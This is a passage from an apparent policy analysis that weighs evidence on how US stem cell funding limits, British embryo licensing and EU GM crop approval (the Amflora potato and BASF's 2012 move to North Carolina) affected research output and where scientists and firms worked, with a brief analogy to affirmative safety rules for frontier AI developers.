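A low ratio could mean that Americans published less or that foreigners published more. The model's estimate for foreign stem cell papers in 2002 and 2003 is only 7 per cent above the RNAi pattern, which gives no clear sign that foreign laboratories took over work Americans had dropped. But the margin of error runs from about 40 per cent below the pattern to twice it, so a substantial shift abroad is still possible.

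Keyvan Vakili of London Business School and his colleagues, in *Progress in human embryonic stem cell research in the United States*, cite interviews from China, India and Brazil. Several interviewees said that regenerative medicine was a strategic field to enter because countries such as the United States were reluctant to pursue embryonic stem cell research. Their remarks help to explain why those countries invested, but not how much less the countries would have invested if the United States had been more generous.

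The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the comparison field. Furman and colleagues repeated their analysis using 93 papers on adult and animal stem cells in place of the RNAi papers. In this version, relative US output in 2002 and 2003 was 0.64, compared with 0.41 in the RNAi version. For 2004 to 2007 it was 1.05, so there was no shortfall.

They prefer the RNAi comparison because scientists could easily switch between types of stem cell. But if Americans had switched from human embryonic cells to adult or mouse cells, American output in other stem cell research would have risen, and the gap measured against that field would be larger than the gap measured against RNAi. It is actually smaller. One possible reason is that the dispute also held back related stem cell research, since many laboratories worked with several kinds of cell. Another is that American scientists were less dominant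 in stem cell research generally than in RNAi, in which case the RNAi comparison exaggerates the loss. The estimates don't show which explanation is right. A shortfall in 2002 and 2003 appears with both comparisons and with a third, which used unrelated papers from the same journals, so the evidence for an early delay is much stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

### Counts that found no decline

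Vakili and his colleagues counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and credited each paper to every country with an author on it. The United States had 34 per cent of these papers, compared with 29 per cent of other stem cell papers over the same years and 34 per cent of RNAi papers. They concluded that American embryonic stem cell research kept pace with these other fields after a brief lag, and that the limits had no significant effect on its overall volume.

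In *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (2012), Löser, Kobold and colleagues also found no decline in the American share of papers. They checked papers by hand and counted only those reporting original experiments with the cells. American scientists led 41.2 per cent of these papers in 2002–2006 (185 of 449) and 41.6 per cent in 2007–2011 (714 of 1,716). They were disputing *The race is on* (2012), in which a group including Owen-Smith and McCormick reported that American publication slowed relative to other countries in 2008–2010 and declined in 2010.

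An early delay is hard to detect in totals over many years, because few papers appeared at the beginning. Löser and colleagues counted only 31 worldwide in 2003, of which Americans led 14. If Americans had led twice as many that year, their share for 2002 to 2011 would have risen only from 41.5 to 41.9 per cent. Both periods that Löser and colleagues compared also come after the limits began, so a steady share across them does not show what happened in 2001.

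Their figures for single years are harder to reconcile with the shortfall. They put the US share at 45 per cent in 2003, when Furman and colleagues found American output at its lowest, and at 37 per cent in 2005, when it was supposedly recovering. This is probably partly because the two groups counted different things. A paper can cite early work on human embryonic stem cells without using the cells, so Furman and colleagues may have measured American interest in a wider subject. The small numbers also matter, because with 31 papers, moving two into or out of the US count changes the US share by more than six percentage points.

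The American share of papers also depends on how a study counts international teams. For 2004, the share was about a quarter in Owen-Smith and McCormick's data and 42 per cent in Löser and colleagues'. Owen-Smith and McCormick put international collaborations in a separate category, whereas Löser and colleagues assigned each paper to its corresponding author's country. If an American scientist led a project with an Israeli colleague, only Löser and colleagues would count the paper as American. Under Owen-Smith and McCormick's method, an increase in international collaboration therefore looks like a decline in American research.

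The equal shares that Vakili and colleagues found are also less reassuring than they look, because countries with restrictive policies produced 28 per cent of other stem cell papers but only 11 per cent of human embryonic ones, which raised the share of every other country, including the United States. If restrictive countries are left out, the United States had about 63 papers for every 100 credited to permissive countries in human embryonic stem cell research, 67 in other stem cell research and 92 in RNAi. US output in human embryonic stem cell research therefore shows almost no shortfall relative to other stem cell research, but falls about a third short relative to RNAi, much as Furman and colleagues found. The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, and much of the remaining dispute is about which field makes the better comparison.

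Löser and colleagues argue that RNAi is a bad choice because any molecular biologist can use it, whereas embryonic stem cells are scarce, difficult to grow and require special training. This is a good explanation of why stem cell research grew slowly around the world. But it would undermine the comparison between American and foreign laboratories only if those difficulties held Americans back more than others, which Löser and colleagues do not show.

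### Deriving new stem cell lines

A count of all papers could hide a loss in the work that the limits discouraged most. Moon and Cho used keywords to sort 993 papers from 1998 to 2008 by subject. Only 94 were about deriving new stem cell lines, while 618 were about differentiation, in which stem cells turn into other types of cell. The US share of derivation papers fell from 25 per cent in 1998–2001 to 14 per cent in 2002–2005, while its share of differentiation papers rose from 25 to 32 per cent. The US share of derivation papers then recovered to 27 per cent in 2006–2008, although the limits were still in force.

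These percentages are based on very few papers. American scientists contributed to two derivation papers in the first period and five in the second. If their share of derivation papers in the second period had matched their share of the whole field, they would have contributed to about eleven, roughly six more than they did. Moon and Cho calculated that chance alone would produce a share this low only about 2 per cent of the time, but they ran similar tests for many countries, subjects and periods, so a few such results are likely by chance.

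The link to the 2001 limits is also less direct than Moon and Cho suggest. They write that the limits prohibited federal money for deriving new lines, but the Dickey Amendment had already done that. The 2001 limits withheld federal money from experiments on new lines, which made those lines less useful to American laboratories and may have given them less reason to derive any.

Most scientists did not use newer lines anyway, which may be why the limits did so little damage to the rest of the field. Owen-Smith and McCormick found that 89 of the 132 papers they examined used lines from Wisconsin, which were eligible for federal money, and 69 used no others. Only 19 papers used or derived lines that the NIH had not approved. The limits may have encouraged some scientists to stay with the Wisconsin lines. But Löser and colleagues report that scientists favoured the same few lines whatever their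 country's policy.

### How American laboratories kept going

Furman and colleagues found that output at 25 leading American research universities fell in 2002 and 2003 and then recovered almost completely. Output at all other American institutions began to fall in 2001 and recovered only partly. The average shortfall was 33 per cent at the leading universities and 46 per cent at the other institutions.

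The researchers' interviews suggest that access to private money was the deciding factor. Harvard, for example, set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors for it by 2006. Several Harvard professors ran separate laboratories for the restricted work. A university without rich donors would have found this much harder, however determined its scientists were to continue. Raising the money and setting up the laboratories also took Harvard several years, which fits the timing of the recovery.

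The federal government also paid for some of the recovery. It spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005 and $88 million in the 2008 fiscal year, according to figures that Furman and colleagues cite. None of the publication studies separates the effect of this money from that of private donations, so they cannot show how American research would have fared without any federal support.

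State money probably came too late to start the recovery. Vakili and colleagues date the end of the American lag to 2005, when state funding became available. But Furman and colleagues found that output began to recover in 2004, and New Jersey, the first state to award research grants, did so only in December 2005. Even in 2007, the states had awarded only a small part of the grant money they had promised.

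State money had a clearer effect on where the research took place. Vakili and colleagues divided the states into those that began funding it in 2005–2006, those that began in 2007–2008 and those that never did. Output followed similar trends in all three groups until about 2007. It then rose sharply in the early-funding states, which included California, where Proposition 71 provided the money, and fell in the states without funding. The later-funding states, Maryland and New York, fell behind at first and recovered after their programmes began. California accounted for 30 per cent of publications and Massachusetts for 12 per cent.

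The timing supports the idea that money caused the split, although states with strong laboratories were also more likely to fund them. The grouping of states is also imperfect, because Vakili and colleagues did not count Wisconsin as a funding state, even though Pew Charitable Trusts' *States applaud new stem cell funding* (2009) reports that Wisconsin built a $750 million centre for embryonic stem cell research.

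According to SSTI, an organization that follows state technology policy, *Assessing state stem cell programs in the United States* (2015) found that researchers in California and Connecticut outperformed their colleagues around the country, while those in New York and Maryland kept pace. *States now fund majority of human embryonic stem cell research* (2010), a Georgia Tech press release, reports that Connecticut devoted 97 per cent of its grants to human embryonic stem cell research, California 75 per cent and New York only 21 per cent. Programmes that concentrated on the restricted work may have done more to expand it, though three or four states are too few to establish a pattern.

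Some of the growth may reflect how scientists labelled their work. Levine said in the press release that state programmes had drawn many scientists into the field, but that it was unclear how many were committed to stem cell research and how many were "relating their work to stem cells" to qualify for grants.

### Working with foreign partners

American scientists could also continue restricted work by collaborating with laboratories abroad. The foreign laboratory could derive or use a newer stem cell line with its own government's money while the American partner did a related part of the work at home. Furman and colleagues found that papers by mixed American and foreign teams fell behind the RNAi pattern in 2001 but not afterwards, while papers by Americans alone did much worse.

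Other evidence for this kind of substitution is weaker than it first appears. Vakili and colleagues found that, from 2002 to 2010, American scientists in the field worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones. The ratio in the comparison fields was only 1.5. They suggest that collaboration may have shielded Americans from restrictions at home.

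But permissive countries also had far more potential partners. They produced 54 per cent of human embryonic stem cell papers, while restrictive countries produced 11 per cent. That is a ratio of 4.9 to 1, compared with about 1.5 to 1 in the comparison fields. American scientists would therefore have worked mostly with people in permissive countries even if they had ignored policy. The 3.9 to 1 ratio mainly reflects how foreign laws affected foreign science, and is weak evidence of how Americans responded to Bush's policy.

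American researchers studying human embryonic stem cells often worked with foreign colleagues, but they had done so from the start. Moon and Cho found that 41 per cent of American papers on these cells overall had foreign co-authors, compared with 23 per cent of American papers on RNAi. In 1998–2001, 10 of the 14 American stem cell papers already had foreign co-authors. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin, who led the first isolation of the cells, had long worked with an Israeli colleague. The number of papers with foreign co-authors rose to 43 in 2002–2005 and 122 in 2006–2008, but their share of American stem cell papers fell to about 40 per cent because the number of papers with only American authors grew even faster.

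Collaboration was most common in derivation, where 26 of 37 American papers had foreign co-authors. Moon and Cho also found that scientists doing this work tended to choose partners in more permissive countries than other stem cell researchers did. One would expect this if the funding rules influenced their choices, although the numbers are again small.

Luo, Flynn and colleagues (2011), in *International Stem Cell Collaboration*, concluded instead that differences in policy had not affected how often Americans collaborated or with whom. They examined 3,176 American stem cell papers from 2008 and found foreign co-authors on 27 per cent, slightly below the 30 per cent for American science as a whole. Most of the main partner countries were also the usual ones. But they included every type of stem cell, and human embryonic cells accounted for less than 3 per cent of the stem cell papers that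 Vakili and colleagues counted from 1999 onwards. Even a large change in embryonic research would hardly have affected the results of Luo, Flynn and colleagues.

### Reprogrammed adult cells

In 2006 and 2007 scientists learned to reprogram adult cells to behave like embryonic ones. This does not require destroying an embryo, so American laboratories could use federal money for it. The new cells gave them another substitute for embryonic stem cells.

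Reprogrammed cells cannot explain the lag of 2001 to 2003 or the start of the recovery in 2004. They had little time to affect the results of Furman and colleagues, whose data end in 2007, or those of Moon and Cho, whose data end in 2008. They matter more for the studies whose data run to 2010 or 2011. Löser and colleagues noticed that growth in embryonic stem cell papers slowed slightly from 2009 and thought scientists might have been turning to reprogrammed cells.

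American scientists took up cell reprogramming early. They led 66.7 per cent of papers on reprogrammed human cells in 2008, but their share fell to 48.6 per cent by 2011 as other countries caught up. If Americans switched from embryonic cells sooner than foreigners did, the US share of embryonic research would have fallen after 2007 even if the 2001 limits had done no lasting harm. But the limits may also have encouraged the switch, and we cannot separate these two causes by counting papers.

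Scientists often used embryonic stem cells as a standard against which to test reprogrammed ones. Löser and colleagues left out 218 papers in which this was the only use of embryonic cells. The exclusion does not seem to affect their result much. If Americans led half of the 218, which is close to their share of reprogrammed-cell research in 2011, including those papers would raise the US share of embryonic stem cell papers in 2007–2011 from 41.6 to about 42.6 per cent.

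The larger problem is that *The race is on* reported its American slowdown for 2008–2010, just as reprogrammed cells were becoming popular. So even if Löser and colleagues are wrong and the slowdown was real, it would be weak evidence that the 2001 limits did lasting damage.

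## Was it strictness or unpredictability that drove researchers away?

There is no good evidence that strict or unpredictable rules drove large numbers of stem cell scientists abroad. Countries with strict laws did much less embryonic stem cell research than expected from their strength in related fields. Unpredictable American policy mostly led scientists to delay projects or work on something else. Pedersen moved to a country that regulated his work more closely but was willing to fund it.

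Commentators mostly expected American scientists to go to Britain or Singapore. *Follow the Money* (Russo, 2005) listed both among the most liberal countries for stem cell research, along with Sweden. But all three required scientists to get official approval before deriving stem cell lines. Outi Hovatta, a stem cell researcher in Stockholm, told Russo that she was very happy with the Swedish law because "we know what we can do, and we know what we can't do."

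### How Britain licenses embryo research

Under Britain's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, nobody may create a human embryo outside the body, or keep or use one for research, without a licence. The Act regulates the research itself, so it applies whether the funding is public or private. Scientists need a licence to derive a new embryonic stem cell line because doing so requires using an embryo.

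The Act also sets limits that no licence can override, even if the applicant shows that an experiment would be safe or valuable. Scientists may not keep or use an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak, the line of cells along which the body starts to form. The law treats this as happening within 14 days, not counting time in storage. Scientists also may not place a human embryo in an animal.

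For everything else, the applicant has to persuade the regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). The Act's original schedule, *Activities for which licences may be granted*, allowed a research licence only if the HFEA considered the work "necessary or desirable" for a listed purpose and was satisfied that the project needed embryos. Each licence covered one project, under one supervisor, for at most three years.

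Licences were originally available only for research into infertility, miscarriage, contraception, congenital disease and the detection of genetic abnormalities. A British scientist who wanted to derive stem cells to treat Parkinson's disease could not have obtained a licence for that purpose. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Research Purposes) Regulations 2001* changed this on 31 January 2001 by adding research into embryo development, serious disease and its treatment. Pedersen announced his move less than six months later.

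HFEA's *Applying for a research licence* describes the current process:

1. The applicant sends the HFEA an outline of the project and usually discusses it with staff.
2. An independent research ethics committee approves the project.
3. The applicant names a person who will be responsible for keeping the laboratory within the law, then submits the application with a fee of £500 to £750.
4. Peer reviewers check that the project meets the legal requirements, needs human embryos, and needs the number and types requested.
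5. The HFEA inspects the laboratory.
6. A licence committee, which considers applications every other month, makes the decision.

The people who donate eggs, sperm or embryos must also consent. The HFEA aims to process most applications within four months of receiving all the information it needs, but applicants must get ethics approval first, so the whole process takes longer.

Getting approval was probably harder when Pedersen arrived. Austin Smith, who directed a stem cell institute in Edinburgh, told Russo in 2005 that the process could be laborious, although it had improved considerably in the previous couple of years. Pedersen called Britain's regulatory environment "perhaps the strictest one in the world", according to BioWorld, and noted that scientists who broke the HFEA's terms could go to prison. He also said he could perhaps accomplish more in Britain than in San Francisco. Britain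 supervised research strictly, but it allowed far more than Germany did.

### Clear rules or public money?

Pedersen could legally derive stem cell lines in California with private money, without the kind of licence Britain required, but he could not get federal funding. Times Higher Education reports that he looked to Britain after the NIH cancelled its review in April 2001, which ended his last hope of public money.

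According to a 2001 comment in Times Higher Education, he cited both the money and Britain's mature attitude to the research. We therefore can't tell from his account which mattered more, and a scientist who has just accepted a large grant may be inclined to compliment his hosts.

Public money probably mattered more than the law in Pedersen's decision to move, but the law made that money possible and more secure. The Medical Research Council could hardly have paid him to derive stem cells for treating disease if the HFEA could not license the work. Once Parliament had approved the research, a change of government was less likely to end his funding, whereas federal support in the United States depended heavily on who was president.

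Few Americans followed him, which also suggests that clear rules were not enough. The new British regulations applied to any scientist who came, but the Medical Research Council offered its special grants to only a few. If clear rules alone had been a strong attraction, more people should have moved without such an offer. This is not a clean test, however, because many Americans may have been content at home.

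Britain's larger budgets came later. The government set aside £40 million for stem cell research in its 2002 spending review, and the Medical Research Council had awarded £12.6 million of its £26 million share by May 2004, according to Hansard (2004), the record of Parliament. In a later document, the UK Government put public spending at about £25 million in 2004–05 and promised up to £100 million over the two years from 2006. A scientist who moved to Britain in 2006 would have found both a settled law and a growing budget, so it would be hard to say which had attracted them.

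Singapore raises the same difficulty. It allowed publicly funded research on embryos left over from fertility treatment, but required scientists to get approval from a hospital board, the health ministry and a government bioethics council before deriving a stem cell line. It also spent heavily on laboratories. Levine's *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that Singapore's appeal, unlike China's, was more specific to stem cell scientists. Low taxes or a good airport would appeal to other biomedical scientists too, so such general attractions would not explain this. But Singapore offered stem cell scientists both permission and money, and Levine measured where scientists would like to work, not where they went.

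### Countries that restricted the research by law

Germany's rules were predictable and very strict. Federal law prohibited deriving new embryonic stem cell lines in Germany. A 2002 law let scientists import and use lines that laboratories abroad had derived before 1 January 2002. The government later moved the cut-off date to 1 May 2007, according to *Globalization of Stem Cell Science*.

The German law was stricter than Bush's 2001 funding limits, although its cut-off date was almost five months later. American scientists could still use newer lines with private or state money. The German law banned the use of those lines however the work was funded, so German scientists had to go abroad to work on them.

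Oliver Brüstle of the University of Bonn told Russo that he thought about leaving Germany every day and that the regulations were sometimes "suffocating". He said many German colleagues felt the same. He also objected that Germany contributed to European research funds that paid for work abroad that was illegal in Germany. Yet he was still in Bonn when he said this, three years after the law was passed.

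*Progress in human embryonic stem cell research in the United States*, by Vakili and colleagues, classifies countries as flexible or constrained to see whether such laws affected research more generally. The ten constrained countries included Germany, France, Italy and Japan. The table gives each country's share of two kinds of papers from 1999 to 2010.

| Country | Policy | Human embryonic stem cell papers | Other stem cell papers |
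|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal funding limits | 34% | 29% |
| United Kingdom | Flexible | 8% | 6% |
| Singapore | Flexible | 4% | 1% |
| Israel | Flexible | 4% | 1% |
| China | Flexible | 6% | 11% |
| Germany | Constrained | 4% | 8% |
| Japan | Constrained | 4% | 9% |
| France | Constrained | 2% | 4% |
| Italy | Constrained | 1% | 4% |
| All flexible countries | | 54% | 43% |
| All constrained countries | | 11% | 28% |

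Countries with constrained policies published 11 per cent of embryonic stem cell papers but 28 per cent of other stem cell papers. A general weakness in biology cannot explain this gap, because these countries clearly had capable stem cell laboratories. Germany's share of embryonic research was half its share of other stem cell research. China had a flexible policy, but its share of embryonic papers was also only about half its share of other stem cell papers, so a flexible policy did not guarantee a high share.

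These figures show that constrained countries did less of this work, but not that their scientists emigrated. German output would have fallen whether Brüstle moved to Britain or stayed in Bonn and switched to mouse cells. Distinguishing emigration from a change of research would require tracing individual scientists, as the MEDLINE study did for the United States.

The gap may also overstate the effect of the laws themselves. Vakili and colleagues counted a country as constrained if explicit policies or prevailing cultural norms held the research back. Brüstle attributed the German rules to religious views, the legacy of eugenics and distrust of new technology. These could have discouraged scientists, funders and embryo donors even without a law. Some countries were also hard to classify. The study counted France as constrained and Spain as flexible, although Russo described both in 2005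 as allowing the research with some restrictions.

After Bush's re-election in 2004, Stafford reports in *Election brain gain?*, Hans Schöler, a department head at a Max Planck Institute in Münster, said Germany had a "unique opportunity" to recruit top scientists. He had spoken to more than 20 worried American researchers. German law was stricter than American law on work with new embryonic stem cell lines, so he must have expected other things to matter to researchers who used them, or had scientists in other fields in mind.

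### What repeated policy changes did to American scientists

American policy on embryo research had been unsettled for decades. President Carter set up a board to oversee it in 1978, but the board never met after Ronald Reagan's election and never approved a project, according to Luo and colleagues. The NIH offered funding in 2000, withdrew the offer in 2001, and funded research on only some stem cell lines until 2009.

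In the months before Bush's August 2001 decision, scientists did not know what the rules would be, and some waited to work with human embryonic stem cells. More than 100 research teams had requested the cells from WiCell, the main American supplier, but only 30 had received them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uncertainty Is Thwarting Stem Cell Researchers*. A WiCell spokesman said another 70 would take them very quickly if federal money were available. Lorenz Studer in New York worked with cells from other primates while he waited. Ali Brivanlou, also in New York, found a private company's terms unacceptable and went on studying frogs.

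Waiting made sense because Bush had promised a decision within weeks. Moving abroad would have taken much longer and been hard to reverse if the decision had been favourable. Uncertainty can therefore keep people where they are, at least for a while, even as it delays their work.

But uncertainty cannot explain the whole American slowdown. Furman, Murray and Stern write that the August decision "clarified a period of policy uncertainty", yet they found that relative American output stayed low in 2002 and 2003. Projects delayed before the decision may explain some of this, but probably not all.

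A lawsuit made federal funding uncertain again. Two adult stem cell researchers, the Christian Medical Association and an embryo adoption agency argued that the NIH's 2009 guidelines violated the Dickey Amendment. In August 2010 Judge Royce Lamberth issued a preliminary injunction that blocked federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research. An appeals court suspended the injunction while it considered the case, according to *Expand and Regularize Funding for Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*. The halt lasted only from late August to early September, but scientists still did not know whether the courts would end the funding permanently.

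Levine surveyed 370 American stem cell scientists that November, as Georgia Tech's *US stem cell research harmed by uncertainty* (2011) reports. California Healthline's *Survey* gives three of the results:

- 50 scientists (14 per cent) were delaying plans for embryonic stem cell research
- 34 (9 per cent) were shifting away from such research in the future
- 44 (12 per cent) said that policy uncertainty was impeding further research

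These percentages understate the effect on scientists who used embryonic cells, because the 370 included people who did not use them. Some of the people who did not use them were affected too, according to the abstract of *Policy uncertainty and the conduct of stem cell research* (2011).

Scientists more often reported a substantial impact from the continuing uncertainty than from the temporary halt, according to the press release *Ongoing policy uncertainty is detrimental for stem cell scientists* (2011). They had put off hiring staff and found it harder to collaborate. Levine recommended that lawmakers who wanted to support the research give federal funding a clear legal basis.

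Levine's survey does not establish that unpredictable rules do more harm than strict ones, because it compared a halt of a few weeks with uncertainty that had no end date. The uncertainty was also damaging because scientists feared a strict outcome. Few would have abandoned the field if they had been waiting to learn whether the NIH would double their grants. The respondents also had an interest in secure funding, and the survey had no comparison group. The published summaries describe delayed and abandoned work but do not mention anyone leaving the country.

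### Requiring proof before permission

Scientists in Britain had to justify every project that used embryos before they could start it, yet the country still produced a larger share of embryonic stem cell papers than of other stem cell papers. This is evidence against the claim that such a requirement will always drive scientists away, and supporters of affirmative safety can reasonably cite it.

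But a competent scientist could prove what the HFEA required. Applicants had to show that donors had consented, and reviewers could judge from the research plan whether the work needed embryos. Under a strict affirmative safety regime, a frontier AI developer might have to prove something that nobody yet knows how to prove. A regulator could then publish clear rules, meet every deadline and still refuse every application. That would put the developer in a position closer to that of a German scientist who wanted to derive a stem cell line than to Pedersen's in Cambridge. Applicants can also fail to get a licence without being formally refused, as in the European Union, where applications to grow GM crops rarely reached approval.

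We cannot tell from comparing countries how much well-designed rules would achieve without funding. Moon and Cho note that many countries with liberal policies also continued to invest public funds in the research. Britain and Singapore had liberal policies and public funding, so their success might reflect the law, the funding or both.

A country that changed its law but not its spending would provide a better test. Germany might have been one such case, since changing its cut-off date gave scientists access to more than five years' worth of newer stem cell lines. But Vakili and colleagues assigned each country a single policy for the whole period, so their figures cannot show whether German research grew after the change or whether scientists who had left came back.

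## What did BASF move in 2012, and why?

BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business, BASF Plant Science, from Limburgerhof in south-western Germany to Raleigh, North Carolina. Based on the company's figures, about 60 of the business's roughly 840 posts worldwide probably moved from Europe to the United States. BASF planned to eliminate more posts than it moved. It kept laboratories in Berlin and in Ghent, Belgium, and abandoned the GM crops it had designed for European fields.

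BASF gave up on those crops mainly because it did not expect to make money from them in Europe. EU rules were part of the reason, since one of its potatoes had waited more than 13 years for permission. But the rules did not stop BASF's laboratory research, and they still applied to the company after it moved to North Carolina.

### How the European Union authorises a GM crop

Before farmers in the European Union can grow a GM crop commercially, its developer needs consent under a 2001 directive. A separate regulation from 2003 covers GM food and animal feed, and the EU assesses those applications from the start. *The General Court has annulled the Commission's decisions concerning authorisation to place* (2013), a press release from the General Court of the European Union, and Hernández San Juan (2015), in *Judgment Commentary*, explain the procedure for cultivation:

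1. The company applies to the authorities of one member state and includes an assessment of the environmental risks.
2. Those authorities report on the application. Other member states and the European Commission, the EU's executive, may object.
3. If objections remain, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser, gives an opinion.
4. The Commission drafts a decision, and a committee of officials from the member states votes on it.
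5. If the committee does not support the draft, it goes to the Council, where national ministers vote.
6. If the ministers cannot decide either way, the Commission grants the consent.

A member state can still ban the crop on its own territory as a safeguard.

This is a form of affirmative safety applied through a market-access rule. The HFEA itself decides whether to license embryo research in Britain, but national governments vote on GM crops after the scientists have reported, and the governments often disagree with the scientists.

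### Amflora's thirteen years

BASF designed its Amflora potato for industrial use rather than food. Ordinary potatoes produce two kinds of starch, amylose and amylopectin. Paper, textile and adhesive manufacturers often want only amylopectin, but separating the two costs too much. Amflora produces only amylopectin.

The main dates in its application come from the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 2 March 2010 concerning the placing on the market* (2010) and from two company statements, BASF (2009) and Food Online's *European Commission Approves Amflora Starch Potato* (2010).

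| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 1996 | A BASF subsidiary applies in Sweden |
| 1998–2004 | The EU approves no GM plants during an informal moratorium |
| 2003 | BASF resubmits its application for cultivation under new rules |
| April 2005 | BASF applies separately for food and feed use |
| 24 February 2006 | EFSA publishes opinions that Amflora is unlikely to cause harm |
| December 2006 | The committee of member states fails to reach a decision |
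| 16 July 2007 | The Council fails to reach a decision on cultivation |
| 14 May 2008 | The Commission asks EFSA for another opinion |
| 24 July 2008 | BASF sues the Commission for failing to act |
| 11 June 2009 | EFSA confirms its earlier conclusion |
| 2 March 2010 | The Commission approves Amflora |

The member states were far from agreement. In the committee, countries with 134 votes supported the draft, countries with 109 opposed it and countries with 78 abstained, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *European Commission Fails to Unite Behind Genetically Optimised Potato* (2006). The draft needed 72.3 per cent of the votes and received 42 per cent. Even if every abstaining country had voted in favour, it would have reached only 66 per cent.

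After the Council deadlocked in July 2007, the Commission could have approved cultivation on its own, but it took another two years and seven months to do so. That delay and the moratorium, which lasted about six years, account for well over half of the time BASF waited.

The Commission hesitated over a gene called nptII, which makes cells resistant to certain antibiotics. BASF's scientists used it as a marker, attaching it to the gene they wanted to add and then treating the plant cells with an antibiotic so that only the modified cells survived. The marker remains in the potato, and critics feared that bacteria could pick it up, making infections harder to treat.

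In February 2007 the European Medicines Agency stressed the medical importance of two antibiotics, kanamycin and neomycin. EFSA replied in April that plants were extremely unlikely to pass the resistance gene to bacteria, and that the gene was already widespread among bacteria. The Commission also received letters of objection from Denmark and Greenpeace, and in May 2008 it asked EFSA to look again. EFSA's new opinion was due that September but was published in June 2009. It reached the same conclusion, although two experts or groups of experts recorded minority opinions.

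On 13 December 2013 the General Court of the European Union annulled Amflora's approval because the Commission had not gone back to the committees of member states after EFSA's 2009 opinion, before approving the potato. BASF had presented that opinion as a confirmation of EFSA's earlier work. The court decided that it was a new assessment and that, together with the minority opinions, it expressed more uncertainty than the earlier ones. Hungary had brought the case with support from France, Luxembourg, Austria and Poland.

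*From Procrastination to Procedural Perfectionism* (2017) reports that the court annulled Amflora's approval because of a procedural fault it had identified itself, not because of Hungary's criticism of the science. The court did not find that Amflora was unsafe. BASF had already withdrawn the potato in 2012, according to PotatoPro's *EU court annuls approval of BASF's Amflora GMO potato*, so the ruling did not cause the withdrawal.

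Part of BASF's difficulty with Amflora was unpredictability. The written procedure was fairly clear about what should happen after a deadlock, but BASF could not tell when the Commission would act, and the approval was not secure even when it finally came.

### How Amflora lost its customers

In December 2008 three leading European starch producers, Avebe, Emsland and Lyckeby, called for the use of potatoes like Amflora, according to PotatoPro's *Starch industry demands swift approval of genetically optimized potatoes* (2008). The EU had just decided to cut subsidies for starch potatoes, and the producers hoped to make up the loss with a more valuable starch. Farmers and the starch industry estimated the benefit at €100 million to €200 million a year. BASF expected its own licence income to peak at €20 million to €30 million a year, a small sum for a company with annual sales of more than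 €62 billion.

But the starch producers had also found other sources of amylopectin starch. Avebe launched one from conventionally bred potatoes in 2005, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *New Potato Starch Possibilities* (2005). Emsland bred its own non-GM amylopectin potatoes during Amflora's long approval process and began processing them commercially in autumn 2009. It welcomed Amflora's approval in March 2010 but decided not to grow the potato that year because the approval came so late, PotatoPro's *Starch manufacturer Emsland Group welcomes approval of Amflora* (2010) reports.

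The delay therefore gave at least one potential customer time to develop a substitute. But Avebe's starch was on sale before EFSA published its first opinion, so Amflora would have faced a conventional competitor even if the Commission had approved it in 2007.

In 2010 Amflora grew on about 244 hectares, of which 150 were in the Czech Republic, 80 in Sweden and 14 in Germany. BASF planned only 17 hectares for 2011 and no deliveries to starch producers, according to GM Watch's *Cultivation of Amflora potatoes plummets* (2011). The *Post-Market Monitoring Report 2011 Amylopectin Potato EH92-527-1* (2012) gives the 2011 area as about 20 hectares, all for seed potatoes.

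BASF said it was concentrating on seed for larger plantings in later years, so this fall may not reflect a collapse in demand. The company also created a problem for itself with seeds from a new strain of GM potato, for which the Commission criticised it in September 2010. We can infer little about how many farmers would eventually have chosen Amflora from two growing seasons, one of which had no commercial starch production planned.

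National bans probably did less damage than the delay. Austria, Luxembourg and Hungary banned Amflora, and Luxembourg did so within a few months of the EU approval, according to GM Watch's *Luxembourg bans BASF's GM potato*. None of them was among the three countries where Amflora grew in 2010. Still, the bans showed BASF that EU approval would not give it access to the whole EU market.

### What moved to North Carolina

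On 16 January 2012 BASF announced that it would concentrate its plant biotechnology on North and South America. GM Watch's *BASF moves GM division out of Europe* (2012) reproduces the press release. It gives the following figures for the three sites that BASF planned to close or shrink:

| Site | Staff before | Posts to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Limburgerhof, Germany | 157 | 11 |
| Gatersleben, Germany | 57 | 0 |
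| Svalöv, Sweden | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 220 | 11 |

BASF planned to transfer 123 posts from the two German sites to other BASF Plant Science sites, "mainly Raleigh", and to cut 78 over two years. It said Europe would have 140 fewer posts overall.

Many reports, including the Slashdot post *BASF Moves GM Plant Research From Europe To US* and the trade magazine Site Selection's *European Vacation*, said that all 123 posts went to the United States. If the other figures are right, this is wrong, because if all 123 had gone there and BASF had cut another 78 in Europe, Europe would have lost 201 posts, not 140. Farmers Weekly's *BASF abandons GM crop production for Europe* correctly describes the 140 as a net loss.

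Subtracting the 78 cuts from Europe's net loss of 140 posts suggests that 62 posts moved out of Europe. The other 61 transferred posts would then have gone to European sites, presumably Ghent and Berlin. This is only an estimate. The 123 transfers and 78 cuts add up to 201, but the three sites were due to lose 209 posts, and BASF did not explain the difference. If the other eight posts were also cut, only about 54 moved out of Europe. More than 62 could have gone to Raleigh if BASF was also creating posts in Ghent or Berlin, because the new posts would have reduced Europe's net loss.

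These figures describe BASF's plan for posts and don't show how many people moved. BASF said it would try to find other jobs within the company for the employees affected, so a scientist in Limburgerhof might have stayed there and joined BASF's pesticide business while someone in North Carolina filled the transferred post. A study of scientists' addresses, like the one for stem cell research, could show how many moved, but nobody appears to have done one.

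BASF abandoned the crops intended only for Europe rather than moving them. It stopped developing the starch potatoes Amflora, Amadea and Modena, the blight-resistant potato Fortuna, a blight-resistant starch potato, and a wheat resistant to fungal disease. There was little point in continuing Amflora in America, since Europe produced three quarters of the world's potato starch, according to a BASF marketing director in BASF's *Amflora makes paper and yarn glossier and stronger*. BASF kept pursuing its existing EU applications for its potatoes in case conditions improved.

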